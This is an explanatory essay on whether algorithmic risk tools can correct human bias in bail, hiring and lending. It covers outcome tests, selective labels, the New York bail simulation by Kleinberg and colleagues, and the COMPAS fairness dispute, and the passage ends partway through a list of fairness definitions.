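# Can learned policies correct human bias, and when is an algorithm better than human judgement?

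## Human bias, learned policies and the difficulty of comparing them

A learned policy is a rule, fitted to past data, that maps the facts of a case to a decision or a recommendation. Given a defendant's age and criminal record, it may return "release" or "detain"; given a loan application, "lend" or "refuse". Courts, employers, banks, hospitals and welfare offices have all tried such rules, mostly as advice to an official who makes the final decision. Supporters argue that judges and recruiters, when unaided, treat some groups worse than others without good reason and treat similar cases differently. Critics reply that a rule fitted to the records of those same people may reproduce their faults. Settling the dispute requires comparing people and rules on the same cases, but the necessary records are nearly always incomplete because past decisions determined which outcomes could be observed.

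Many of these decisions take very little time. At a bail hearing, an American judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail, and in most jurisdictions the hearing lasts a few minutes (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018, *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*). Recruiters hiring software engineers spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, according to research cited in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025).

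### Bias and noise

Bias is a systematic difference in the treatment or assessment of people that their relevant characteristics do not justify. It is explicit if the decision-maker is aware of the attitude behind it, and implicit if not. As an example of explicit bias, Li and colleagues quote a recruiter at an elite professional services firm who told an ethnographer, "She plays squash. Anyone who plays squash I love." Implicit bias is harder to establish. Hiring managers in an Eastern European experiment gave less attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names, which a person can easily do without noticing, but a record of attention can't prove what the managers were aware of. Some psychologists define implicit bias more broadly. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* also includes the bias of people who cannot keep an activated stereotype in check.

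Economists distinguish between accurate and mistaken beliefs about groups. In statistical discrimination, the decision-maker uses group membership as a clue to something hidden, and the belief about the group is accurate on average. A judge who knows that one group has a higher rearrest rate may detain a member of it whose own risk is low. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found evidence of both statistical discrimination and racial bias in New York City. Many economists, like this paper, use "bias" in a narrower sense that excludes statistical discrimination. The definition above includes it, since nothing about the low-risk defendant justifies the detention. Beliefs about groups can also be mistaken, as when managers in one firm wrongly rated women as having less "potential" than men. Good data should correct a mistaken belief, but they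 will not remove statistical discrimination, and a rule fitted to accurate data may well reproduce it.

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, and it can occur without any group being worse off. In Miami and Philadelphia, where cases reached bail judges more or less at random, moving from the strictest judge to the most lenient raised a defendant's chance of release by 53.6 percentage points, though the standard deviation across judges was only 4 points. Noise also occurs within one person's decisions. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts and algorithms (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), cites evidence that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, so that the ruling in one case makes the opposite ruling more likely in the next.

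### How researchers detect human bias

In an audit experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are alike except for a randomly chosen trait, usually signalled by a name, and count the replies. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts, and Kline and colleagues could identify 23 individual companies as discriminating with high confidence. Men and women fared about equally overall because firms that favoured men were offset by firms that favoured women.

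Randomisation makes this strong evidence of unequal treatment at the first stage of hiring. It provides little evidence about practices that disadvantage a group through some other trait, such as a criminal record that reflects heavier policing. Researchers also cannot use this method to study bail decisions, because they cannot send fictitious defendants to a hearing.

Researchers check such decisions for bias with the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed. If loans to minority applicants are repaid more often than loans to white applicants, the bank may be holding minority applicants to a higher standard. *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains why comparing average repayment rates can mislead. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. Most successful applicants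 in group A have a 95 percent chance, and most in group B have an 85 percent chance. Group B will default more often, so the averages will suggest that the bank favours B, even though it held everyone to the same standard. The test has to compare marginal applicants, those who only just qualified for a loan.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found a way to estimate the risk of marginal defendants, those a judge only just decides to release. In their model, a judge releases a defendant of race $r$ when the expected risk of misconduct is no higher than a threshold $t_r$, so the marginal defendant's risk equals the threshold. A judge is biased against Black defendants if $t_{white} > t_{Black}$, and in that case marginal white defendants should have a higher rate of misconduct after release. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, and any extra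 rearrests among the lenient judges' defendants came from people whom a stricter judge would have detained. In 256,253 cases from Miami (2006–2014) and Philadelphia (2010–2014), about 23.6 percent of marginal white defendants were rearrested before their case ended, against 1.4 percent of marginal Black defendants. Among all released defendants, Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often.

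The 22-point gap is large but imprecise, with a standard error of 10 points. When Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020), in the study's *Online Appendix*, split the estimate by city, the gap was 26 points in Miami, where trial judges took weekend bail shifts once or twice a year. It was 4.5 points in Philadelphia, but the standard error there was 18 points, so that estimate is no evidence either way. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, showed that the validity of such a test also depends on how closely decisions are tied to the outcome and on how bias is defined. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang then corrected their definition, which had compared defendants alike in everything but race. It now compares the marginal white defendant with the marginal Black defendant, who may also differ in other ways, such as the charge they face. Reweighting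 the sample so that the two groups had the same recorded characteristics left the estimate almost unchanged, which suggests that charges and records do not explain the gap.

The outcome test cannot detect accurate statistical discrimination. To capture that as well, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated how often New York judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This comparison left 4.2 points (62 percent) of the 6.8-point gap in release rates.

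Training people to be less biased has a poor record. Worden, Najdowski and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias Training for Police*, evaluated a one-day course that 14,471 New York police officers took in randomised order between May 2018 and April 2019. They found no significant effect on racial disparities in stops, arrests, searches or the use of force. In medicine, *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers*, a systematic review, found that only 6.5 percent of studies measured what providers did after training and none measured what happened to patients.

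In the one good counterexample, *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025), researchers sent managers at a global engineering firm a seven-minute video just before they drew up a shortlist. Across 10,433 vacancies between July and December 2022, a woman's chance of being shortlisted rose by 3 percentage points and a foreign national's chance of being hired rose by 2.1 points, though the effect on hiring women was not significant. But the video included an explicit request to bring in people from underrepresented backgrounds, so managers may have changed their criteria or obeyed an executive without becoming less biased in judging merit.

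### Simple rules against expert judgement

The idea of replacing judgement with a formula is much older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians, who combined the facts of a case in their heads, with statistical rules that combined such facts mechanically. The rules usually did as well or better. Robyn Dawes and others extended the result over the following decades, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites this work as background to today's prediction tools. In a 2001 survey, which Li and colleagues quote, Reid Hastie and Dawes concluded that expert judgements are "virtually never better than a mechanical judgment rule".

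Part of the explanation is that experts use less information than they think. Judges say they weigh many factors when setting bail, but in an experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a two-factor rule best explained the decisions of 75.5 percent of participants. A person who in effect applies a short formula inconsistently will tend to do worse than the same formula applied consistently.

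An algorithm can predict better than experts without predicting well. A common measure of a risk score is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would achieve an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score would achieve 1. A review of six instruments used before trial found values between 0.64 and 0.73. The older literature also doesn't settle how formulas compare with judges in a courtroom, where the judge has seen things the formula has not. Laboratory comparisons usually give the person and the formula the same short list of relevant facts. This removes any insight the judge might have gained from meeting the defendant, but also the police reports and victim statements that might have misled the judge.

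### How a learned policy is made

The developer begins by choosing a target variable, the recorded outcome that the rule will predict. Courts care about crime, but the available records are of rearrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a rule that predicts rearrest perfectly will still overstate their risk of offending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failure to appear in court. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the same fault in recommender systems, whose developers want to know users' preferences but predict their clicks.

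The next step is fitting, in which a program searches past cases for the combination of inputs that best predicts the target. If the target is itself a human decision, such as who got an interview, the rule may learn the recruiter's bias. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that the rule can unlearn that bias only if the recruiters' decisions were noisy, or inconsistent, enough to let through some applicants from the disfavoured group, because the data would otherwise contain no results showing that those applicants were good.

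Leaving race or sex out of the inputs does not reliably remove bias. Age and postcode can stand in for race, and ignoring sex leads to overestimates of women's risk of reoffending, because women reoffend less than men with similar records. Adding inputs can also do harm, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common advice to use every variable available. When the target is rearrest, a defendant's neighbourhood may improve the prediction mainly because it indicates where the police patrol.

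The fitted rule gives a probability, and somebody has to set the threshold above which the court will act, deciding, for example, whether a 35 percent chance of rearrest counts as high risk. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives (action against people who would not have had the bad outcome), and raising it produces more false negatives (failure to act against people who do). The right balance depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so data alone can't determine it. A threshold can also distribute the mistakes unevenly between groups, and the usual measures of group fairness define "evenly" in conflicting ways.

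Finally, somebody acts on the score. The same score could lead to a text message about the court date, cash bail or jail, and the choice between these affects people unequally. In the Miami and Philadelphia data, the median bail was 6,000 dollars, and only 57 percent of defendants met the monetary conditions for their release. A rule that set the same bail for the same risk would keep poorer defendants in jail and let richer ones out. If an official decides whether to follow the score, they may also follow it for some groups and override it for others.

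### Selective labels

It is difficult to tell from old records whether a finished rule would have done better than the people who made the decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this difficulty while advising a company that made very small loans. Suppose, for example, that ten people applied for loans. The loan officer lent to six and refused four, and the algorithm, run afterwards on the same files, would also have lent to six.

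| Applicants | Loan officer | What happened | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | lent | repaid | would lend |
| 4 | lent | repaid | would refuse |
| 5 | lent | defaulted | would lend |
| 6 | lent | defaulted | would refuse |
| 7, 8 | refused | unknown | would lend |
| 9, 10 | refused | unknown | would refuse |

The officer had two defaults in six loans. The algorithm would have had one from applicant 5, plus any from applicants 7 and 8, whose outcomes are unknown because they never received loans. Its total would therefore be one, two or three defaults in six loans, so it could have done better than the officer, the same or worse. This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are visible only for people who received a particular decision, in this case a loan.

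The records show who was right when the algorithm is stricter than the officer (applicants 4 and 6), but not when it is more lenient. D'Amour measures the resulting uncertainty as $(1+\ell)$ times the share of people whom the human refused and the algorithm would accept, where $\ell$ is the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative. Here the share is two in ten, so with equal weights the difference in error rates can lie anywhere in a range 40 percentage points wide. This uncertainty makes it hard to test the most attractive promise made for algorithms in criminal justice, which is that they could release more people safely.

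One possible fix is to assume that applicants 7 and 8 would have defaulted at the same rate as approved applicants with similar files. This works if the officer decided on the file alone, but fails if there were unobservables, facts that the human decision-maker saw and the data do not contain. For example, applicant 7 may have mentioned in conversation that the business had closed. In court, an unobservable might be a gang tattoo or a convincing show of remorse. Much of the dispute over human and algorithmic judgement is about whether such impressions carry information or are only noise, and old records alone can't settle it.

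Researchers have several partial solutions. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that named the difficulty, and later work on bail make use of noise in judges' decisions. Some judges are more lenient than others, so the outcomes of defendants they release show what those detained by stricter judges might have done. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes treating cases on which experts reliably agree as if their outcomes were known, which is reasonable only if the agreement comes from expertise rather than shared prejudice. The problem remains open, and Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy were still revising their 2022 paper on it, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, in November 2025.

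### Omitted payoffs

Even complete data on outcomes would not settle the comparison if the person was pursuing a different goal from the one the rule was designed for. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have thought that the defendant's job and two children justified it. If decisions are scored only on rearrest, both look like errors. Researchers use the term "omitted payoffs" for goals that the target variable leaves out. The problem is severe in sentencing, where judges weigh retribution and deterrence, and milder in bail, where the law gives them a narrow task. This is one reason so much of the research concerns bail.

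Researchers can test for omitted payoffs, but only one at a time. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found similar results for particular kinds of crime, and they cited earlier evidence that marginal white defendants were no more likely than marginal Black defendants to hold a formal job afterwards. They also found more bias among inexperienced judges. This fits error better than a hidden goal, since it is hard to think of a legitimate goal that judges would abandon as they gain experience.

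Some of what looks like noise is ambiguous in the same way. A strict judge and a lenient one may agree about a defendant's risk but disagree about how much risk justifies jail. The outcome then depends on which judge the defendant happens to get, and better predictions of risk would not change that.

### Three decision systems

"Human against algorithm" covers three systems: human-alone, in which a person decides unaided; human-with-algorithm, in which a person sees the algorithm's output and then decides; and algorithm-alone. In the notation of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the algorithm's prediction is $f(X)$, where $X$ stands for the recorded facts, and the human's is $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ stands for the unobservables and $\varepsilon$ for noise. In human-with-algorithm, the person is supposed to contribute $U$ while the algorithm's prediction reduces $\varepsilon$. But the person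 may ignore a good prediction, or defer to it in the very cases where $U$ matters.

Some of the systems are also harder to measure than others. In past cases, people usually made the decisions that took effect. We can rerun an algorithm on those cases, but we cannot rerun a loan officer on last year's applicants to see what the officer would have decided without the score. A randomised trial can compare the two systems that involve a person, officers with the algorithm and officers without it. Chance gives both arms about the same number of would-be defaulters. If the arm with the algorithm has ten fewer defaults, its officers must have refused ten more would-be defaulters, and any further increase in refusals fell on people who would have repaid. The trial therefore identifies the difference in errors, provided that how the officer reached a decision does not affect how the loan turns out.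 The algorithm alone is the hardest to test, although people make the boldest claims about it, because the same trial gives only upper and lower limits on its errors.

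## Replacing bail judges' rankings in New York City with predicted risk

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) makes one of the boldest claims for letting an algorithm decide alone. It estimates that a learned policy for bail decisions in New York City could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing a larger share of defendants, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without any rise in crime. "Crime" here means missed court dates and excludes robberies and assaults, because New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear.

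No judge ever used this algorithm, and the estimates come from a simulation on old records. Most of the work was comparing the model fairly with the judges, which was harder than training it.

### The data and the model

The records cover arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Of 1,460,462 cases, 758,027 reached a judge who had to decide on release. The working paper of the same title, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), describes the steps in detail, and its main figures differ from the published ones by about a tenth of a percentage point. In its data, judges released 73.6 percent of defendants. Of those released, 15.2 percent missed a court date and 25.8 percent were rearrested before their case ended.

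The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed a court date before, and gives each final group a probability. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record (including past failures to appear), but not race or ethnicity. Kleinberg and colleagues trained the model on released defendants, the only ones with known outcomes, and tested it on cases it had not seen.

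The model's AUC was 0.707, no better than that of many risk scores already in use. A model with a modest AUC can still improve on judges' decisions, depending on how well the judges rank defendants by risk. Even a weak model could improve on releasing people at random, though no model could improve on a perfect ranking.

Judges seem to have misjudged the riskiest defendants. The model gave the riskiest 1 percent a 62.6 percent chance of missing court, yet judges released 48.5 percent of them. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed a court date. If the judges had released them because of something reassuring they noticed in the courtroom, that rate should have been much lower than predicted.

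Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, would also have beaten the judges. The boosted trees' gains were about 25 percent larger than the regression's, mostly because the trees were better at identifying extreme cases. Only 30.6 percent of the cases that either method put in its riskiest 1 percent appeared on both lists.

### Whom strict judges detain

Kleinberg and colleagues looked at which additional defendants stricter judges detain, to find out whether judges misjudge risk or are just reluctant to jail people. If judges rank defendants by risk, a strict judge should detain everyone a lenient judge would, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release.

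In New York, as in Miami and Philadelphia, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, depending largely on who was working that day. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary systematically with the judge's leniency. They sorted the judges into five groups by release rate. The most lenient fifth released 82.9 percent of defendants. Compared with that group, the release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower for the next fifth and 22.3 points lower for the strictest fifth.

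For every 100 defendants they see, the most lenient group of judges releases about 83 and the second most lenient about 76, so the second group detains seven more. If the second group had ranked defendants as the model did, all seven would have been among the 12 with the highest predicted risk. Only about two were. The other five had lower predicted risk, while riskier defendants were released.

To measure how much difference this made, Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated detaining more of them, in order of predicted risk. This avoids the problem of selective labels, because everyone the simulation detained had actually been released, so their outcomes were known. The extra detentions by the second most lenient group of judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Detaining the same number of people in order of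 predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 percent. Across all four stricter groups, detaining by predicted risk required 48.2 percent as many extra detentions as the judges made to achieve the same reduction.

The method assumes that released defendants with the same predicted risk are equally risky on average, whichever judge released them. This would be false if the lenient judges were especially good at spotting dangerous people in the courtroom, and their skill would then be mistaken for the model's. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the lenient judges' releases alone and used it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the model would have predicted too few missed court dates, but its predictions closely matched the outcomes.

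They also compared each judge's more lenient days with the same judge's stricter days and found no sign that judges released more people when they had private reasons to think the defendants safe. This is the most convincing part of the study because it shows that judges misrank defendants and doesn't rely on guesses about how anyone in jail would have behaved if released.

### Re-ranking every defendant

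The 41.9 percent reduction in jailing requires more guesswork because it involves releasing people whom the judges detained. Kleinberg and colleagues split their data into three parts. They trained the model on the first, used the second to impute (fill in) missing outcomes, and tested the model on the third. In the test, they ranked all defendants by predicted risk and simulated releasing those with the lowest risk first until they reached a chosen release rate. If this meant releasing someone the judges had jailed, they assigned that person the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

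When the simulation ranked defendants by predicted risk and kept the judges' release rate, missed court dates fell from 11.3 per 100 defendants to about 8.5. When it instead held missed court dates at the judges' level, the share of defendants in jail fell from 26.4 percent to about 15.4 percent. The model also did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads.

Imputation gives the right answer only if detained defendants are no riskier than released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, judges never release young defendants with a certain gang tattoo, so outcomes among the young defendants they do release understate the risk of those they detain.

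Two checks limit how much unobserved factors of this kind could distort the results. One split the gain at the judges' release rate into the part from jailing risky people and the part from releasing safe ones. Most of the gain came from jailing risky people, whose outcomes are on record.

The other check made an extreme assumption against the model, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. Even then, 58.3 percent of the reduction in missed court dates remained, as did 44.2 percent of the reduction in jailing. That means about 14 percent fewer missed court dates or 18.5 percent fewer people in jail. These figures are safer to rely on than the headline ones, which assume that the judges' private information is worth nothing.

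### Black and Hispanic defendants

Black defendants made up 48.8 percent of the sample and Hispanic defendants 33.3 percent. Together they made up 88.9 percent of the people judges jailed and 90.1 percent of those the unconstrained model would jail. The Black share was a few points higher under the model than under the judges, and the Hispanic share was slightly lower. Kleinberg and colleagues then tested three constraints, all at the judges' overall jailing rate.

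| Constraint on the model | Black and Hispanic share of those jailed | Effect on missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 24.7% fewer than under the judges |
| Jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges did | 88.9% at most | Almost the same reduction |
| Keep each group's share of the jail no higher than its share of defendants | About 82% at most | Still fewer than under the judges |
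| Keep each group's share no higher than the lower of those two limits | About 82% at most | Still fewer than under the judges |

The model could therefore reduce missed court dates and racial disparities together, contrary to the common prediction that risk tools must make disparities worse. But to apply the constraints, the court would rank each racial group separately and stop detaining Black or Hispanic defendants once it reached the limit, so two people with the same predicted risk could receive different decisions because of their race. If the total number in jail stays the same while the Black and Hispanic share falls from 88.9 to 82 percent, the court must also jail more white defendants. The table shows only who is in jail, not how often the model would wrongly detain people in each group, which became the main issue in the dispute over risk scores in Florida.

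### The predicted judge

To find out why the judges did badly, Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a second model on the same recorded facts to predict the judges' decisions. This "predicted judge" estimates how likely the judges are to jail a defendant with a given file. Its training data did not include whether defendants came to court, so it could learn about risk only through the judges' decisions.

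The predicted judge, which reproduces the judges' habits without their courtroom impressions, did better than the real judges. If those impressions helped judges, it should have done worse. The table starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges and shows the results when each method chooses which of them to detain. It includes the second most lenient group of judges for comparison.

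| Who chooses the extra detainees | Fall in missed court dates from 6.6 points more detention | Extra detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Predicted judge | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Risk model | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Part of this could have been a "wisdom of the crowd" effect, since the predicted judge averages over many people, whose errors may cancel out. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained separate models on single judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also outperformed the real judges.

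The simplest explanation is noise in the judges' decisions. When a judge departs from their usual pattern, the cause must be something outside the file, perhaps the defendant's manner or the judge's mood, and on average these departures made decisions worse. Psychologists call the remedy "judgmental bootstrapping", which means replacing experts with a model of their own judgments. Because the finding is an average, a judge could still make good use of a few courtroom facts, such as a relative's promise to drive the defendant to court, but lose more by reacting to irrelevant ones.

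Making the judges consistent would also solve only part of the problem. The predicted judge achieved roughly half of the risk model's improvement over the judges, so the rest must come from correcting errors the judges make consistently. The judges were fairly consistent about low-risk defendants and least consistent about high-risk ones, some of whom they treated as low-risk.

### Too much weight on the current charge

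*Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Sunstein, 2019) argues that the algorithm beat the judges largely because they consistently put too much weight on the offence that brought the defendant to court. Sunstein calls this Current Offense Bias and compares it to availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The charge is the most vivid fact at a bail hearing. A judge who relies on it too heavily will underestimate the risk posed by a shoplifter who has missed six court dates and overestimate the risk posed by someone with a clean record who faces a serious charge.

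The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Sunstein himself notes in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, on the Blog of the APA (2023), that Kleinberg and colleagues gave it only two brief sentences. Judges do consider a defendant's past. In New York, 79 percent of the defendants they detained had missed a court date before, compared with 41 percent of those they released. A judge may also be strict about serious charges for reasons other than risk, in which case the extra weight on the charge would reflect a preference.

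### Which judges make mistakes

This last possibility is a problem for the whole comparison, since almost any decision can look sensible if we assume the judge has enough private information and unusual enough preferences. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test that allows for both. He estimated that at least 20 percent of New York judges still make systematic prediction mistakes, meaning that their decisions are inconsistent with accurate predictions of risk based on the recorded facts.

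Suppose a judge predicts risk accurately and detains anyone whose risk is above a threshold. The threshold may vary with, say, the defendant's age, but everyone in the same age group faces the same one. Within that group, the people the judge releases must then be less risky than the people the judge detains. Now sort the group into ten bands by predicted risk. Let $r_i$ be the share of released defendants in band $i$ who missed court, and $q_j$ the share of detained defendants in band $j$ who would have missed it. Accurate prediction requires

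$$r_i \le q_j \quad \text{for every pair of bands } i \text{ and } j.$$

For example, a judge fails the test if 40 percent of released defendants in the top risk band missed court, but at most 30 percent of detained defendants in the bottom band would have. The judge's private information can't justify these decisions, because if it had given good reasons to trust the high-risk defendants who were released, more of them would have come back to court.

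Nobody can observe $q_j$, but the lenient judges' cases put an upper limit on it. Suppose lenient judges release 90 out of 100 defendants in a band, and 9 of the 90 miss court. If all 10 detained defendants would also have missed court, the total would be 19, so it can't be higher than that. A stricter judge with similar defendants releases 80, of whom 8 miss court, so at most 11 of the 20 defendants this judge detained, or 55 percent, would have missed court. Unlike imputation, this calculation does not assume that detained and released defendants with similar files are equally risky.

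*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports results for the 25 judges who heard the most cases, 243,118 in all, over the same five years. About half of the judges failed the test when tested individually. With 25 tests, some failures will occur by chance, and correcting for this lowers the share to between 20 and 32 percent, depending on which characteristics the test allowed to affect a judge's threshold. The share was highest when the test allowed different thresholds for felonies and lesser charges, so neither being stricter about felonies nor overweighting them can explain all of the mistakes.

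The 20 percent is a minimum, because the test allows for any private information that could fit the data, so a judge who ranks defendants badly may still pass. This helps to reconcile the result with the earlier finding that the model beat all 25 of the busiest judges. That finding relied on imputation, which makes no allowance for judges' private information, whereas Rambachan allows for as much as the data permit.

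Where the evidence was clear, the judges who failed underreacted to risk, treating the safest and the most dangerous defendants too much alike. Their largest errors were all in the two lowest and two highest risk bands, and most involved Black defendants. In the six middle bands, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate prediction.

Rambachan and Ludwig simulated replacing the error-prone judges with an algorithm in all their cases, and compared the worst plausible results under each system. Which did better depended on how much harm society attributes to detaining someone who would have come to court. The algorithm did better for most values of that harm, but for a wide middle range (0.3 to 0.8 in their units) it did no better than the judges, and sometimes worse. But Rambachan found that replacing judges only where they make systematic mistakes dominates the existing system.

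A likely reason is that the judge's private information is most useful in the middle risk bands, where the file alone does not settle the matter. Using an algorithm for those cases discards that information without correcting any proven error. At the extremes, the recorded facts predict risk well, and judges demonstrably underuse them. On this evidence, a court would do better to let an algorithm handle the clearest cases and leave the doubtful ones to judges.

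One weakness of the test is that it assumes facts missing from the data affect the judge's view of risk but not the judge's reluctance to jail someone. A judge may know that a single mother is high risk because she often misses court for lack of childcare, and still release her for her children's sake. If such cases are common, the test will count some deliberate leniency as misjudged risk.

### Missed court dates, rearrests and real courtrooms

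Failure to appear depends less on policing than rearrest does, but it is still a crude measure, because a defendant who flees the state counts the same as one who forgets the date. Many people also care more about new offences than about missed hearings. In the simulation, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced rearrests by 11.1 percent and rearrests for violent crimes by 15 percent at the same jailing rate. A model trained specifically on murder, rape and robbery cut rearrests for those crimes by 57.3 percent. Any bias in whom the police arrest also biases these figures, and they hold only if nobody else commits the crimes that a jailed person would have committed.

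The results do not seem specific to New York. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, this time predicting a combined measure of missed court dates and rearrests. The gains were smaller, at 18.8 percent less crime or 24.5 percent fewer people in jail. This dataset did not identify the judges, so the figures depend on imputation and could not be checked by comparing strict and lenient judges.

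The New York judges already received a recommendation based on a local non-profit's six-item checklist, which included whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. They were therefore not strictly "unaided", and the study compares an algorithm alone with judges advised by a simple algorithm. The checklist predicted poorly and the judges seem to have given it little weight, but this also shows that giving judges a score does not guarantee better decisions.

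The simulation differs most from a courtroom in assuming that the court follows every recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that real judges would override some, which could make the results worse or better. They found some encouragement in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which researchers gave bail guidelines based on statistical predictions to a random half of 16 judges. Over 1,920 cases, the judges with guidelines released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already achieving their own goals would have ignored the guidelines. But a judge might also follow a guideline to avoid blame if a released defendant commits a crime, so the experiment is weak evidence that the judges had been mistaken.

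In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions in real courts, where judges often override them. Measuring how a score changes judges' decisions requires an experiment like the randomised trial in Wisconsin, not just a simulation on old records. In 2019 New York State restricted the conditions under which judges can set bail, and Rambachan and Ludwig caution that nobody yet knows how far judges' errors from 2008 to 2013 persist under the new rules.

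## COMPAS in Florida and why measures of fairness conflict

In the 2010s, judges in Broward County, Florida, could consult a risk score when they decided whom to release before trial. The score came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that Northpointe, now called Equivant, sold to courts across the United States. Most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and the program turned more than 100 facts about them, not including race, into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

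In May 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both were broadly right about the numbers but used different definitions of fairness. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic method of prediction can satisfy both.

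### The two sets of numbers

The analysis behind the story, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, started with the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014. Reporters matched these people to criminal records up to April 2016 and kept 7,214 pretrial defendants with two years of follow-up. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because Northpointe advised agencies in its guide to take more interest in those scores. "Reoffend" here means a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic offences and arrests for missing court.

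| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's accusation is based on the false positive and false negative rates in the fourth and fifth rows, and Northpointe's defence is based on the last row. The individual scores also support the defence. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants with a score of 7, 60 percent of white and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended.

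ProPublica answered that Northpointe was looking at the test from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway, and in Broward that chance was much greater for Black defendants.

The gap remains when only high scores count as predictions of reoffending. At that cut-off, ProPublica found false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7, so these factors explain only part of the gap.

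ProPublica made one mistake in applying the two-year limit. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this mistake raised the calculated overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent, so the percentages in the last row of the table are too high. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the accusation still holds.

### Three definitions of a fair score

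*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) set out the definitions that the two sides were using. Here $S$ is the score, $Y$ is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not, and $R$ is the group.

- **Calibration.** People with the same score reoffend equally often, whatever their group: $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, R)$ is the same in both groups for every score $s$.
- **Predictive parity.** Among people above the cut-off $c$, the same share reoffend in each group: $P(Y=1 \mid S>c, R)$ is the same in both.
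- **Equal error rates.** The groups have the same false positive rate, $P(S>c \mid Y=0, R)$, and the same false negative rate, $P(S\le c \mid Y=1, R)$.

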